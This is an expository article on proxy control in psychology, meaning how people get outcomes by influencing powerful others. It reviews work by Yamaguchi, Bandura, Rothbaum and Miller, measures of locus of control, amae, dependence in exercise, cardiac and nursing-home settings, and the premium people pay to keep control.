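# Proxy control: gaining a sense of control through powerful others

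## What proxy control is

Proxy control, or proxy agency, means getting a wanted outcome by influencing someone else who has the means to produce it. For example, a child gets an expensive toy by asking a parent, or an employee gets a promotion by persuading a manager to take the case to the chief executive. The proxy is whoever acts, or seems to act, on the other's behalf, and can also be a doctor, a government, a god or a machine. The idea belongs to a large branch of psychology that studies how people get what they want and whether they believe they can. Reich and Infurna (2017), in *Perceived Control*, count at least 4,000 articles applying the ideas of a single 1966 paper by the American psychologist Julian Rotter. Most of that work concerns people who act for themselves.

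In a chapter of Matsumoto's *The Handbook of Culture and Psychology* (2001), Susumu Yamaguchi, a psychologist at the University of Tokyo, classifies control by who acts. He gives the example of an owner who can get a car repaired in three ways. Fixing it alone is personal control, taking it to a dealer is proxy control, and fixing it with family or friends is collective control, because the owner acts as a member of a group. Yamaguchi defines "control" as causing an intended event, partly because this definition leaves open who causes it.

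He also divides personal control by whether the person acts openly. For example, a master of rakugo, Japanese comic storytelling, finds his disciple's singing too loud and compliments him on it instead of telling him to stop. The disciple is proud for a moment, then takes the hint. Yamaguchi calls this indirect personal control. It somewhat resembles proxy control because the master gets his way through another person, but the disciple's silence is itself what the master wants, whereas the dealer's work is a means to what the car owner wants. Yamaguchi thinks people who prize autonomy will prefer open personal control, while those who put harmony with others first will tend to prefer indirect, proxy and collective control.

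Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, reached nearly the same division from a general theory of agency, the human capacity to influence events by one's actions. In *Agency*, he lists individual, proxy and collective forms. People exercise proxy agency when "they influence others who have the resources, knowledge, and means" to act for them. Because this requires influence, a tenant exercises proxy agency by ringing the landlord until the boiler works again, but not if the landlord replaces every boiler in October whether or not anyone calls.

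Yamaguchi is less consistent on this point. He first defines proxy control as control by someone else for a person's benefit, which would include the tenant with the October boiler and a patient under anaesthetic. He later narrows it to cases where people know what they want, find someone powerful and induce that person to help, sometimes by presuming on a close relationship (*amae* in Japanese). This takes social skill, so he distinguishes it from merely relinquishing control. The narrower definition agrees with Bandura's and is better, because the broader one doesn't distinguish people who steer their helpers from people who are lucky to have them. Yamaguchi also holds that the requester, rather than the benefactor, typically controls the situation. That seems too strong, because a parent asked to buy a toy can still refuse.

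### Changing the world and changing oneself

One can also sort control by what changes. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) define primary control as trying to bring the world into line with one's wishes, and secondary control as trying to bring oneself into line with the world. Someone with a decayed tooth exercises primary control by having a dentist treat it, and secondary control by finding out beforehand what the dentist will do, so as to be less frightened. Rothbaum and his colleagues expect the two kinds to occur together, as they do when people negotiate. They suspect that secondary control usually comes after primary control has failed, though they call the evidence on the order far from clear-cut.

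Going to the dentist is both proxy control and primary control, because it changes the tooth. Rothbaum and colleagues list two forms of dealing with powerful others: a primary form, in which people try to manipulate the powerful or imitate their abilities, and a secondary form, in which people associate with the powerful for the sake of the association. Yamaguchi identifies proxy control with the primary form. The secondary form is vicarious control, which means feeling powerful by aligning oneself with and submitting to a powerful other. Vicarious control can leave the outside world unchanged, as when a football supporter feels powerful after a win without having affected the score.

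Comparisons between cultures depend on whether proxy control counts as primary or secondary. Weisz, Rothbaum and a colleague argued in 1984 that Americans rely more on primary control and the Japanese more on secondary control. Yamaguchi objects that proxy control is a form of primary control, and that East Asians may well use it more. He cites a questionnaire study by Seginer, Trommsdorff and Essau in which Malaysian students scored higher than German students and about the same as North Americans on belief in primary control, but higher than both on belief in proxy control. The Malaysians seem to have been just as keen to change their environment, but through other people. One survey of students is weak evidence about whole cultures, but it does show how a theorist who defines primary control as direct action on the environment, as Heckhausen and Schulz did in 1995, could mistake reliance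 on proxies for a lack of interest in outcomes.

### Having control and believing in it

Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms from this literature, including proxy control. She first distinguished between objective control, subjective control and the experience of control. Objective (actual) control is how far an outcome depends on what a person does or asks. Subjective (perceived) control is the person's belief that they can affect the outcome, which often differs from their actual control.

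*Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges* (Haidt and Rodin, 1999) describes a classic experiment in which Glass and Singer played loud bursts of noise to two groups. They told one group that pressing a button would end the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they really had to. Nobody pressed it, so both groups sat through the noise, but the belief that they could stop it made the group with the button find it less unpleasant and show less helplessness afterwards on tasks that called for persistence.

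People's beliefs about control also depend on who acts, even when no one has any control. Yamaguchi and colleagues told participants that the sum of the digits on four lottery tickets would decide whether they had to take a bitter drink. Some participants drew all four tickets, while others drew one and believed that three group members were drawing the rest. The odds were the same either way, but Japanese participants and American women thought they were safer when the group drew, while American men thought they were safer drawing alone. The experiment did not test proxies, but trust in a proxy is probably prone to the same error.

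Researchers disagree about whether actual control matters psychologically when the person doesn't notice it. Ellen Langer, who did much of the early work on illusions of control, wrote in 1979 that nearly every researcher would agree that gaining or losing control has psychological significance only when the person recognises it. Haidt and Rodin interviewed researchers and found no such consensus. Animal researchers in particular think conscious recognition isn't necessary. Seligman and Visintainer, for instance, injected rats with live tumour cells and gave some of them escapable shocks and others inescapable ones. The rats given inescapable shocks were more likely to develop tumours and die. Whatever the rats made of their situation, it affected them without their putting it into words. Actual control also matters outside psychology, because a person without it may not get what they want,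 however confident they feel.

### Belief in powerful others

Rotter's 1966 paper introduced locus of control, a person's general belief about what decides the outcomes in their life. People answered his questionnaire by choosing between paired statements, and their answers placed them on a single scale from internal to external. People at the internal end thought outcomes followed from their own behaviour, while those at the external end, according to UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)*, put outcomes down to either chance or the actions of others. The score therefore did not distinguish belief in luck from belief that someone else, such as a boss, was in control.

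Hanna Levenson's questionnaire from the early 1970s has 24 statements, eight for each of three scales: internal, powerful others and chance. People rate how much they agree with each statement, so someone can score high on two scales at once, or on none. *28 Measures of Locus of Control* (Halpert and Hill, 2011) reprints all 24. Several of the statements about powerful others describe powerlessness, such as having little chance against strong pressure groups, and one concerns car accidents that depend on the other driver. But another reads "Getting what I want requires pleasing those people above me", and another describes making one's plans fit the desires of people with power. Someone who agrees with those two may be describing a method of getting what they want, but the total score does not distinguish them from someone who has given up.

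Early theorists counted all this as a lack of control because they defined control as having outcomes depend on one's own actions. Rothbaum and colleagues also describe evidence for this view. People who credited outcomes to powerful others, luck or their own severe lack of ability tended to be passive, withdrawn and submissive. Experimenters could produce both the explanations and the passivity by exposing people to failure or to noise they could not stop. In 27 of the 38 studies in one review, failure made people more inclined to blame outside causes. These findings made it look as though people had learned that they were helpless and had stopped wanting control.

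Rothbaum and his co-authors read the same findings differently. They argued that people rarely give up wanting control and instead change how they pursue it. If submissive people had really stopped caring, they would not go to the trouble of seeking out powerful others or keep submitting long after it had stopped benefiting them. This argument is open to challenge, as Rothbaum and his colleagues partly concede, because whether fitting in with the world counts as "control" is a matter of definition, and much of their evidence comes from experiments that other people designed for other purposes. The idea of proxy control does not depend on that definition, since believing that powerful people decide outcomes leaves open whether one can influence those people. Rothbaum and his colleagues even expect those who manipulate the powerful to credit their own effort and ability for the result, so someone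 who uses proxies successfully might look thoroughly internal on Rotter's internal-external dimension.

Research with Levenson's scales gives the critics some support. Levenson and Miller's *Multidimensional locus of control in sociopolitical activists of conservative and liberal ideologies* found that a stronger belief in powerful others went with more political activism among liberal students but less among conservatives. Evidently some people who think the powerful run things take that as a reason to put pressure on them. *The Levenson locus of control scales*, a statistical test of the questionnaire, found that a three-part model fitted people's answers well and that only the chance score reliably predicted later depressive symptoms. However, Halpert and Hill list several studies in which high scores for powerful others went with stress, depression or passive coping. Given the content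 of the eight statements, these correlations cannot show whether the unhappy people relied on the powerful or could not get the powerful to listen.

The belief that outside forces control one's outcomes is not always mistaken. Haidt and Rodin cite the Coleman report of 1966, which found that Black and White American children differed little in how much they valued achievement but differed in locus of control. Some researchers concluded that unresponsive institutions had taught Black Americans to expect outside forces to control their outcomes. A child who learns this may have judged correctly how little control she has.

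### From wanting to getting

Proxy control can be divided into the steps between a wish and its fulfilment. In the car example, the owner wants her car running by Friday. She has to be able to influence the dealer, which means reaching him, making herself understood and perhaps paying him. The dealer has to be willing to take the job, and his mechanics have to be able to do it. The outcome is whether the car is running by Friday.

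The chain can fail at any point. If the owner cannot say what is wrong, the dealer may repair something else. If he is fully booked, he may be unwilling to take the car, and even if he is willing, his mechanics may be unable to fix it. She can also be mistaken about any of these steps. Bandura, as Haidt and Rodin explain, separated the belief that some behaviour would produce an outcome from the belief that one can carry out that behaviour. With a proxy, a person can have such beliefs about both herself and the proxy. The owner may be sure that the dealer can fix cars but doubt that she can get him to fix hers. Researchers call her confidence in the dealer's ability proxy efficacy, and a person can have plenty of it without having any influence.

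This also shows the problem with judging proxy control by results. If the car runs on Friday, she got what she wanted, but the fault may have been a damp lead that dried out by itself. To credit her with control, we have to know what would have happened if she hadn't asked.

### Measuring the difference that asking makes

Psychologists studying how animals learn met the same problem. In 1967, in work that Haidt and Rodin review, Robert Rescorla showed that animals respond to how far one event depends on another. Psychologists had long supposed that a dog learns to connect a bell with food because the two occur together, but Rescorla found that this is not enough. In the same year, Seligman and Maier argued that animals learn how far an outcome depends on their own actions. Dogs that had received unavoidable shocks in a harness later failed to escape shocks they could easily have escaped.

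The usual measure of such dependence is contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"). It is the probability of the wanted outcome if a person acts, minus its probability if the person does not. For proxy control the act is a request:

ΔP = P(outcome, with a request) − P(outcome, without a request)

A ΔP of 1 means the outcome happens whenever the person asks and never otherwise. At 0, asking makes no difference. A negative value means asking makes the outcome less likely, as with an official who refuses whatever people seem to want.

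Three cases with invented numbers illustrate this. A responsive doctor treats patients who ask. A patient recovers with probability 0.8 after asking and 0.3 otherwise, so ΔP, the difference, is 0.5. A benefactor gives the same whatever anyone asks, and the recipient gets what she wants with probability 0.9 either way, so ΔP is 0. A friend is willing to help with a legal dispute but knows no law. The chance of winning is 0.35 if the person in the dispute asks him for help and 0.3 otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05.

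One more step connects these figures to the chain. Suppose that the proxy acts with probability *a* after a request and *b* without one, and that the outcome follows with probability *s* if the proxy acts and *f* if the proxy does not. Then the chance of the outcome is *as* + (1 − *a*)*f* with a request and *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f* without. Subtract, and what remains is

ΔP = (*a* − *b*)(*s* − *f*)

A person's proxy control is the difference that asking makes to whether the proxy acts, multiplied by the difference that the proxy's action makes to the outcome. If either difference is zero, the person has no proxy control. This assumes that asking affects the outcome only through the proxy's action. The assumption fails when, for example, a patient feels better merely for having seen a doctor.

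| Invented case | Chance with a request | Chance without | ΔP | Effect of asking on whether the proxy acts | Effect of the proxy's action on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive doctor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Benefactor who gives regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Willing but incapable friend | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The last two columns assume that the doctor and the friend act only on request, that the benefactor always acts, and that without the benefactor the recipient's chance would be 0.1. The friend has little ability to help, so even complete influence over him would make little difference. The benefactor is considerably more effective than the other two proxies, but the recipient has no control.

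She also has the best prospects. Her chance of a good result is 0.9 and the patient's is 0.8, so anyone who cared only about this one outcome would be right to choose her position. But if she comes to want something else, or if the benefactor changes his habits, she can't bring the gifts back into line with her wishes by asking, whereas the patient has a way of affecting his result.

She may not realise any of this. Suppose she asks every time and receives a gift nine times in ten. She naturally concludes that asking works. From her experience she can estimate well how likely a gift is when she asks, but not how likely it is when she doesn't, and calculating ΔP requires both. To learn the second probability, she would have to stop asking for a while, and the more she needs the gifts, the less likely she is to try that.

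## Getting a powerful person to act, and the dependence that can follow

Most people who need a proxy have to find one, unlike the woman with the generous benefactor. In his chapter for Matsumoto's handbook, Yamaguchi calls proxy control essential for the survival of people in a weak position, such as children and junior employees. They lack the skills, knowledge and power to change their surroundings themselves, so they need to be good at finding powerful people they can get to help. The most powerful person is often the wrong choice. A junior employee may know that the chief executive decides who gets promoted, but if she never meets him, her own manager is more useful to her.

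Sometimes a person needs only an introduction. Yamaguchi counts go-betweens as proxies too, and cites Bian and Ang's survey of 1,008 workers in China and 512 in Singapore, in which intermediaries played an important part in connecting people who were changing jobs with their new employers. He expects go-betweens to be more popular in East Asia than in the West because they spare people a direct confrontation, but the survey included no Western workers for comparison.

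After finding a possible proxy, a person has to get his help. A car dealer will help for money, and a doctor has a professional duty to help. Someone who can offer no payment and has no claim on the proxy's duty must depend on persuasion or goodwill. She then has to leave the work to him, which saves her effort, but she gives up direct control and misses a chance to learn how to do the job. She can supervise him, but if she checks every step, she saves very little effort.

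Finally, she has to judge the result, which can be hard. A car owner goes to a mechanic because she doesn't understand cars, so she also can't tell whether he replaced a part that would have lasted for years. If an employee doesn't get a promotion, she may not know whether her manager never raised the matter or argued well to a chief executive who had already chosen someone else, and so she may not know whether she needs a better advocate.

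### Amae

Yamaguchi's main example of winning someone over is *amae*, which the Japanese psychoanalyst Doi described in the 1970s as a key to understanding how Japanese people think. *Day-to-day experiences of amae in Japanese romantic relationships* (Aikawa, Chuong and Marshall, 2010) defines it as expecting a close other's indulgence when one behaves inappropriately. A child shows amae when she asks for an expensive toy, counting on her parents' love, but not when she asks for lunch. An employee shows it when she asks a boss she has been friendly with for years to push for a promotion that she may not deserve. A stranger who made the same request would probably be refused. Amae can therefore get people things that they wouldn't get through their own efforts or an ordinary request.

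Yamaguchi accepts that none of this makes people more confident at the task itself. But he argues that people who pick the right person and win them over can become more confident in handling relationships. The relationship may also benefit, because the requester comes to trust a benefactor who delivers, and the benefactor feels valued for being trusted with the matter. In *Further Clarifications of the Concept of Amae* (2004), Yamaguchi also distinguishes amae from dependence. He argues that someone showing amae exerts control over the other person, whereas a dependent person has given up control. That distinction seems too sharp, because a child can be expert at wheedling her parents and still depend on them.

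In a survey that Yamaguchi describes in Matsumoto's handbook, he and Kim asked more than 1,000 Japanese people, including junior and senior high school pupils, college students and other adults, open-ended questions about amae. The respondents associated amae with love, acceptance and trust, but also with dependency, unpleasantness, selfishness and childishness. When asked about allowing amae in someone else, they saw a closer relationship and benefits to both people, but also immaturity and trouble for the person who has to provide the favour. Whether they accepted amae depended on how close the two people were and on the context.

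Because the respondents answered in their own words, their ambivalence is probably real and not a product of the researchers' categories. But the survey recorded what people think of amae, not whether successful requests build confidence, as Yamaguchi claimed. Testing that claim would require measuring people's confidence before and after a run of successful requests. The word's meaning may also have been changing. According to EN-ICHI, a Japanese publication on family and community, Doi remarked in 2007 that people who hear "amae" now think only of one-sided pampering or childish selfishness, which he had never meant by it. Some of the respondents who called amae selfish may have been thinking of a different behaviour from the one Doi and Yamaguchi describe.

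The trouble that respondents said amae can cause the provider can also limit how much control it gives. Yamaguchi cites Taketomo's view that amae is welcome only when both people agree to it. An employee can draw on her boss's friendship until he gets tired of it, and she may not know his limit until she has passed it.

### The price of relying on others

Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, is less enthusiastic about proxies, though he understands why people want them. In laboratory studies, people prefer to have control when it takes only a simple response and carries no risk. Outside the laboratory, control usually takes long hours of practice to acquire and more work to keep up as techniques change. It also brings responsibility. A company president has a great deal of power but has to answer for decisions that go wrong, and Bandura thinks this is why such jobs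 need to come with privileges and large rewards. Many people would rather influence someone who has power than have it themselves.

He names two drawbacks of relying on a proxy. People restrict their own efficacy, meaning what they can do for themselves, and their security becomes vulnerable because it depends on the competence and favour of others. A patient with an excellent surgeon is in trouble if the surgeon retires, and a courtier is in trouble if the king comes to dislike him, even if the king is as capable as ever.

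Bandura also thinks that relying on proxies can lead to more reliance. People who doubt their own ability turn to proxies, as they did in Miller's experiments on yielding control. While the proxy does the work, they get fewer opportunities to build the skills to do it themselves. They therefore have little reason to become more confident, and they turn to the proxy again.

There is good evidence that confidence affects what people attempt. Bandura and his colleagues raised the confidence of people with phobias to a low, medium or high level by having them master more and more threatening tasks. The more confident people then managed to do more. Their extra practice could also have explained this, so in a further experiment participants only watched someone else cope with what they feared, until their confidence reached a low or medium level. Again, those with more confidence did more. They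 had presumably also seen more of the model's techniques, so confidence may not fully explain the result, but the two experiments together make it hard to believe that confidence has no effect.

The claim that reliance prevents learning is less secure. Bandura says that people's own successes influence their confidence most, and someone who hands over a task misses those successes. But he lists three other influences: seeing similar people succeed, hearing from others that one is capable, and noticing how calm or agitated one's body is. One participant with a severe phobia gained considerable confidence just from watching, so a person may learn something from a proxy who works in full view. Bandura also notes that some self-doubt helps learners, because people who feel supremely capable see little need to prepare. A person with low confidence might therefore study harder instead of finding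 a proxy.

Even where reliance prevents learning, it need not do harm. In an invented example, a son fills in his mother's tax return correctly nine times in ten. On her own, she would have a 0.6 chance of getting it right in her first year, 0.7 in her second, 0.8 in her third and 0.9 from then on. Learning to do it herself would therefore lead to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 more incorrect returns, on average, than leaving it to him. So far she has lost nothing by relying on him, because if he moves abroad after five years she faces those extra errors then instead of at the start, and if he never moves she never faces them.

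She does lose if she has forgotten how to fill in the form, or if learning gets harder as she ages. She also loses if he leaves in the year when a mistake would be most expensive, or if five years of having him do it have convinced her that she can't, so she never tries. Bandura's loop is mostly about that last danger, which is why researchers testing it have measured people's confidence as well as their behavior.

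### When the instructor is absent

Exercise classes are a convenient place to test the loop because an instructor plans the session, sets the pace and keeps people going, and then the course ends and they have to manage without her. Researchers distinguish self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own ability, from proxy efficacy, their confidence in the instructor's ability.

*An Exploratory Investigation of the Relationship between Proxy Efficacy, Self-efficacy and Exercise* (Bray, Gyurcsik and colleagues, 2001) studied 127 women on a ten-week fitness programme. In the third week the women rated their confidence that they could do the exercises, fit classes into their schedules and overcome obstacles to attending. They also rated their instructors' ability to communicate, teach and motivate. The researchers then recorded attendance for four weeks. Among the 33 women who were new to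 exercise, the two kinds of confidence together explained 34% of the variance in attendance, including 12% that only confidence in the instructor explained. These figures are rough because the group was so small. Women who trusted their instructors more also tended to have more confidence in themselves, which is some evidence against the view that trusting a proxy is itself the problem.

Bray, Gyurcsik and colleagues later developed a questionnaire to measure this trust. In one test, they exposed 70 women new to exercise, aged 21 on average, to different styles of leadership and choreography to alter their confidence in the instructor. The results gave the questionnaire preliminary support. But to learn about dependence, researchers also have to ask how much people rely on the instructor and what they do when the instructor is absent.

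*The Dilemma of Proxy-Agency in Exercise*, Shields's 2005 doctoral thesis, compared people who preferred a lot of contact with an instructor with people who preferred little. Even in a class with an instructor, those who wanted more contact had weaker intentions and less confidence in their ability to do the exercises and organise their own exercise. They were also less confident that they could cope if the class suddenly disappeared. People who relied more on the instructor tended to have less confidence in themselves and more confidence in her.

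Shields then looked at what people did when they faced losing their class. Those who preferred more contact were less likely to choose an activity they would manage themselves. They were less confident about whatever alternative they chose, expected or got less satisfaction from it, and thought it was more difficult. They also had less experience of exercising alone and gave the instructor more responsibility for what they did in class.

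This fits Bandura's loop, but people who have seldom exercised alone may simply find it difficult and sensibly look for an instructor. If so, the instructor did not make anyone less capable, and some of them might not have exercised at all without her. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to follow people over time and compare those who started out equally confident.

In cardiac rehabilitation programmes, staff supervise exercise for people recovering from heart trouble, many of whom stop exercising within six months of finishing. Bray, Brawley and Millen (2006), in *Relationship of Proxy Efficacy and Reliance to Home-Based Physical Activity*, followed 28 men and 16 women, aged 59 on average, as they moved from a programme to exercising at home. *Relationships between proxy reliance and exercise self-management perceptions*, which describes that study, reports that heavier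 reliance on staff went with less confidence in managing exercise at home. It also describes a 12-week study of patients new to rehabilitation, aged 65 on average. Those who relied heavily on staff differed from those who relied little in both confidence and persistence after the programme, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' initial confidence.

*Too much of a good thing?*, which seems to belong to the same larger project, followed 95 patients at two sites for four months. A month after the programme, patients who had relied heavily on staff were less confident and less persistent in managing their own exercise than those who had relied on staff less. The difference in confidence remained when the researchers adjusted for confidence late in the programme. This is the best evidence here for the second half of Bandura's loop, because earlier differences in confidence are unlikely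 to explain the whole gap.

The effects were modest. Between the end of the programme and a month later, the heavy reliers' confidence and self-managed activity each changed by less than 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The study also did not assign patients to rely heavily or lightly on the staff. Sicker or more anxious patients may have relied on the staff more and also found it harder to carry on alone, and adjusting for confidence would not remove every such difference.

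Other cardiac studies suggest that trusting the staff helps patients. Bray and Cowan (2004) found that patients' confidence in the staff in week 3, together with their attendance, predicted their confidence in their own ability to exercise in week 10, accounting for about 71% of the variance (adjusted R² = 0.71). Patients with more confidence in the staff late in the programme also had stronger intentions to exercise after it ended. In 2013, Bray, Saville and Brawley had patients imagine working with a member of staff who was either supportive or neutral. Those who imagined a supportive one reported more confidence in that person, and more confidence in themselves, both in class and exercising on their own. Imagining an encounter is very different from months of real exercise, but if trust in a proxy simply replaced trust in oneself, these patients should have reported less confidence in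 themselves.

This is probably because trust and reliance have different effects. *Proxy efficacy in cardiac rehabilitation* reports that patients who think highly of the staff become more confident and attend more reliably, while those who come to rely heavily on the staff's help tend to be less confident and to drop out. Shields found that trust and reliance often go together, so in any one class, some people who trust the instructor learn from her while others leave everything to her. Asking people only how good they think she is will not distinguish the two groups.

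People can also keep exercising but remain dependent on an instructor. *Sustaining physical activity following participation in a joint pain exercise and education* followed people as they moved from 12 weeks of supported sessions to a more independent phase. Many became less sure that they were doing the movements correctly. One, whom the researchers classed as having kept up the exercise, still preferred classes because "I know I'm doing it right because there's someone there". Another would go only to classes taken by the specialist who had led the original sessions. Both were successes as measured by physical activity, but their success depended on someone continuing to run the classes, and in the second case on that specialist.

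### Helplessness that gets a response

The proxies in the exercise studies wanted people to become independent, but a helper can encourage dependence without meaning to. The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues found this when they watched staff help nursing home residents wash and dress.

*Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) describes a ward with 48 residents and six staff. Four observers recorded what happened there for an hour each morning over 11 days. The residents did things for themselves more often than they acted dependently. Staff almost always helped when residents acted dependently, but most often did not respond when residents did things for themselves. Of the three kinds of staff behaviour the observers compared, supporting independence was the rarest.

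Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, watched 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days and recorded 1,428 acts, 865 of them by staff. Here too, dependent behaviour usually brought help. But independent behaviour also led to help that supports dependence more often than to encouragement. For example, when a resident started to dress herself, staff were more likely to take over than to tell her she was doing well.

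Baltes explains these mornings in terms of contingency. Suppose that staff respond to 95% of a resident's dependent acts and 10% of her independent ones (the numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the one on the first ward). Acting dependently rather than independently then raises her chance of getting attention by 85 percentage points. Unlike the dogs in the helplessness experiments, which could do nothing about the shocks, she has a method that works nearly every time.

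Dependence can be a way to control other people. A resident who gets few visitors can have a nurse's company for ten minutes by letting the nurse button her cardigan. In *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age*, Baltes (1996) argues that people learn dependence from those around them, rather than simply becoming dependent as they age, and that it can be a resourceful adaptation to the losses of old age. Someone who finds dressing slow and painful may do well to accept help and save her strength for something she enjoys more.

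The resident's control is limited, however. On a ward like the one Barton and her colleagues watched, staff often take over regardless of what she does, so she may have little influence over whether she gets help. If she wants someone to stand by while she dresses herself, she has even less influence, because neither struggling with a button nor asking for help is likely to bring that about.

It is less clear whether the staff's habits made residents less capable. Residents on both wards went on doing most things for themselves, though the staff did little to reward it. Barton and her colleagues suggest that residents found this rewarding in itself, or that people other than the staff encouraged them. A later replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, observed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. Again, help followed dependent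 acts and nothing in particular followed independent ones. But the residents' behaviour was very stable across the three occasions, and was similar for people who had lived there for longer and shorter periods. If the staff's attention were steadily training people into dependence, those who had lived there longest should have been the most dependent. The replication therefore gives no sign that help and dependence kept reinforcing each other, though the training may have happened in the first few weeks, or the frailest residents may have died and left the hardier ones behind.

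### How people keep their skills

Relying on others cannot erode a skill that a person has already lost or never had. A man with paralysed hands does not get worse at shaving by letting someone shave him, and he can still decide whether to grow a beard. *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, for which researchers shadowed 17 people, separates making a decision from carrying it out. Older people with physical impairments can generally decide how they want to live, but often need others to carry out their decisions. A helper who shaves the man still lets him use his ability to decide, but one who also decides when he gets up and what he wears takes over decisions he could have kept making.

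When a person can do a task, or could learn to, it matters whether they or the proxy does the parts they will later have to do alone. People leaving the joint-pain programme needed to book their own classes and judge how hard to push themselves, but someone can attend a well-run class for months without practising either. *Proxy efficacy in cardiac rehabilitation* describes an intervention in which, instead of the usual supervision, staff concentrated on teaching patients to monitor themselves and plan their exercise. Patients in such a programme still rely on the staff, but they practise what they will later have to do without them.

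People can also lose confidence while their skills remain intact. Bandura describes research by Ellen Langer in which people did worse at things they were good at when they had a subordinate role or a label that implied inferiority. Even the presence of a very confident person could worsen their performance. An obviously brilliant proxy may have this effect without taking over any of the work. The proxy's good opinion of the person may help to prevent it. In Shields's third study, exercisers who believed that their instructor thought them capable were more likely to attribute their results to lasting causes that were within themselves and under their control. An instructor who corrects someone's posture and clearly expects her to remember it next time helps her without suggesting that she will always need help.

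People who rely on proxies also need to keep up their skill at getting help. A child who can talk her parents into buying a toy can't use the same approach on a bank manager, because amae works only in close relationships. The person who will attend only one specialist's class is in a similar position. Bandura called the security of such people vulnerable because it depends on the competence and favour of others, and it is most vulnerable when it depends on one person. Someone who has changed doctors twice and knows how to complain to a landlord may be no better at medicine or plumbing than they are, but she can find a new proxy if she loses one.

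## When people hand over control and when they keep it

Someone who knows how to find a proxy still has to decide whether to use one. While trying to explain why control makes unpleasant events easier to bear, the psychologist Suzanne Miller suggested how people make this decision. In *Controllability and Human Stress* (1979), she reviewed experiments on whether control reduces stress. People seemed to prefer having some control over an unpleasant event, and they were calmer while waiting for one they could control. Even control they never used seemed to calm them, as the unpressed button did in Glass and Singer's noise experiment. Controllable events may also have hurt less, though Miller pointed out weaknesses in the methods and gaps in the evidence.

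People who could control unpleasant events were calmer than people who could predict them equally well but do nothing about them, so predictability alone doesn't explain why control helps. Miller explained this with her minimax hypothesis, named for minimising the maximum danger. People with control believe that relief comes from a stable source, their own response, so they expect to limit how bad things will get. People without control may get the same relief this time, but they have no guarantee of getting it next time. For example, a dental patient who can stop the drill by raising her hand may never raise it, but she knows that the pain will not get worse than she can stand.

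*Sense of control buffers against stress*, a more recent study with two large online samples, also links a sense of control to lower stress. But the journal *eLife* notes in its assessment that the design did not separate control from how often people won rewards, and winning may itself be calming.

### Limiting the worst outcome

If people want control because it limits the danger, they should give it up to anyone who can limit the danger further. Suppose a woman has to react quickly to avoid electric shocks (the numbers are invented). When she does the task herself, she is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 6 shocks, for an average of 4 and a worst result of 6. If a slow but steady partner does it for her, she always gets 5. Under the minimax rule she should let him do it, because her worst result falls from 6 to 5, even though she will get more shocks on average.

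Another partner gets 2 shocks in 19 sessions out of 20, but in the other session he panics and gets 20. His average of 2.9 is lower than hers, but under the minimax rule she should keep control because his worst result is much worse than hers. Someone who wanted the fewest shocks on average would make the opposite choice with both partners.

In experiments Miller described in 1980, she and her associates led people to believe that they were better or worse than someone else at coping with an unpleasant event. Those who thought they were better dealt with the threat themselves, and those who thought they were worse readily handed control to the other person. The people in control then did the work and worried about failing, while the people who had yielded were protected without that strain.

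The minimax hypothesis predicts this, but so does the assumption that people care only about averages, because a partner who is better at avoiding shocks will usually have both a better average and a better worst result. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to offer people partners like the steady one and the brilliant one.

Miller's review found that control is calming, but the people in control here were under more stress, probably because their control was harder to exercise. Anyone can press a button, but a person who has to perform well to avoid harm may fail, so she can't rely on her own response for relief. If she doubts her skill, she can therefore feel better by handing the task to someone more capable, but she may then enter Bandura's loop, in which she never gets the practice that would make her more confident.

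*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* tested more directly whether difficulty makes people willing to yield control. Participants rated how secure they felt when they made their own decisions and when a controlling manager decided for them. On an easy task, they felt more secure deciding for themselves, by an average of 2.27 points. On a hard task, they felt more secure under the manager, but by only 0.78 points, and the 95% confidence interval just included zero. Difficulty clearly made people less attracted to deciding for themselves, but the evidence that they felt safer under the manager is weaker.

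People who have just done badly may also resist giving up control. In *Psychological Reactance and the Relinquishment of Control*, participants did either adequately or inadequately on a task and learned that a partner had done about as well as they had or better. Those who had done adequately gave up more control of the next task when their partner had done better, but those who had done inadequately did not, although they had at least as much reason to. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist when one's freedom feels threatened. If they are right, some of the people who most need a capable proxy will be slow to accept one.

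### Paying to keep control

Several experiments have found that people will give up money to make their own decisions. For example, *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) analysed the choices of 50 people who had to pick the better of two coloured shapes. In one block of trials, the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one earned nothing. In another, the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The researchers asked participants to work out what rules, if any, made some shapes better. There were none, and everyone was right half the time.

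After 120 trials, participants could either keep choosing or leave each choice to an adviser. They knew that the advisers were computer algorithms, and they saw each one's accuracy and fee. They paid the fee only if the adviser chose correctly. For example, if the prize is £10, an adviser that is right 90% of the time and charges £3 is worth 0.9 × (£10 − £3) = £6.30 per trial. A participant choosing for herself can expect only £5, so she should use the adviser.

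Delegating was the better option on half the trials, but participants delegated on only 29% of all trials. When they would have done better to delegate, they kept the choice nearly half the time. They made the opposite mistake, delegating when they should have chosen for themselves, only about 5% of the time. Their decisions cost them about £0.70 per trial on average.

The researchers also estimated how good an adviser had to be before a participant was as likely to delegate as not. On a trial with a prize, someone who only wanted money would reach that point at £5. Participants reached it at £8.15 on average, so they would forgo up to about £3.15 to make the choice themselves, an amount economists call a control premium. When participants stood to lose money, the premium was £4.18, which was not reliably different.

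Overconfidence explains some of this, but probably not most of it. At the end, participants estimated that they had been right about 57% of the time, when the true figure was 50%. After allowing for each person's estimate, premiums of £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses remained. On those figures, overconfidence accounts for about a fifth of the premium for gains and a sixth for losses.

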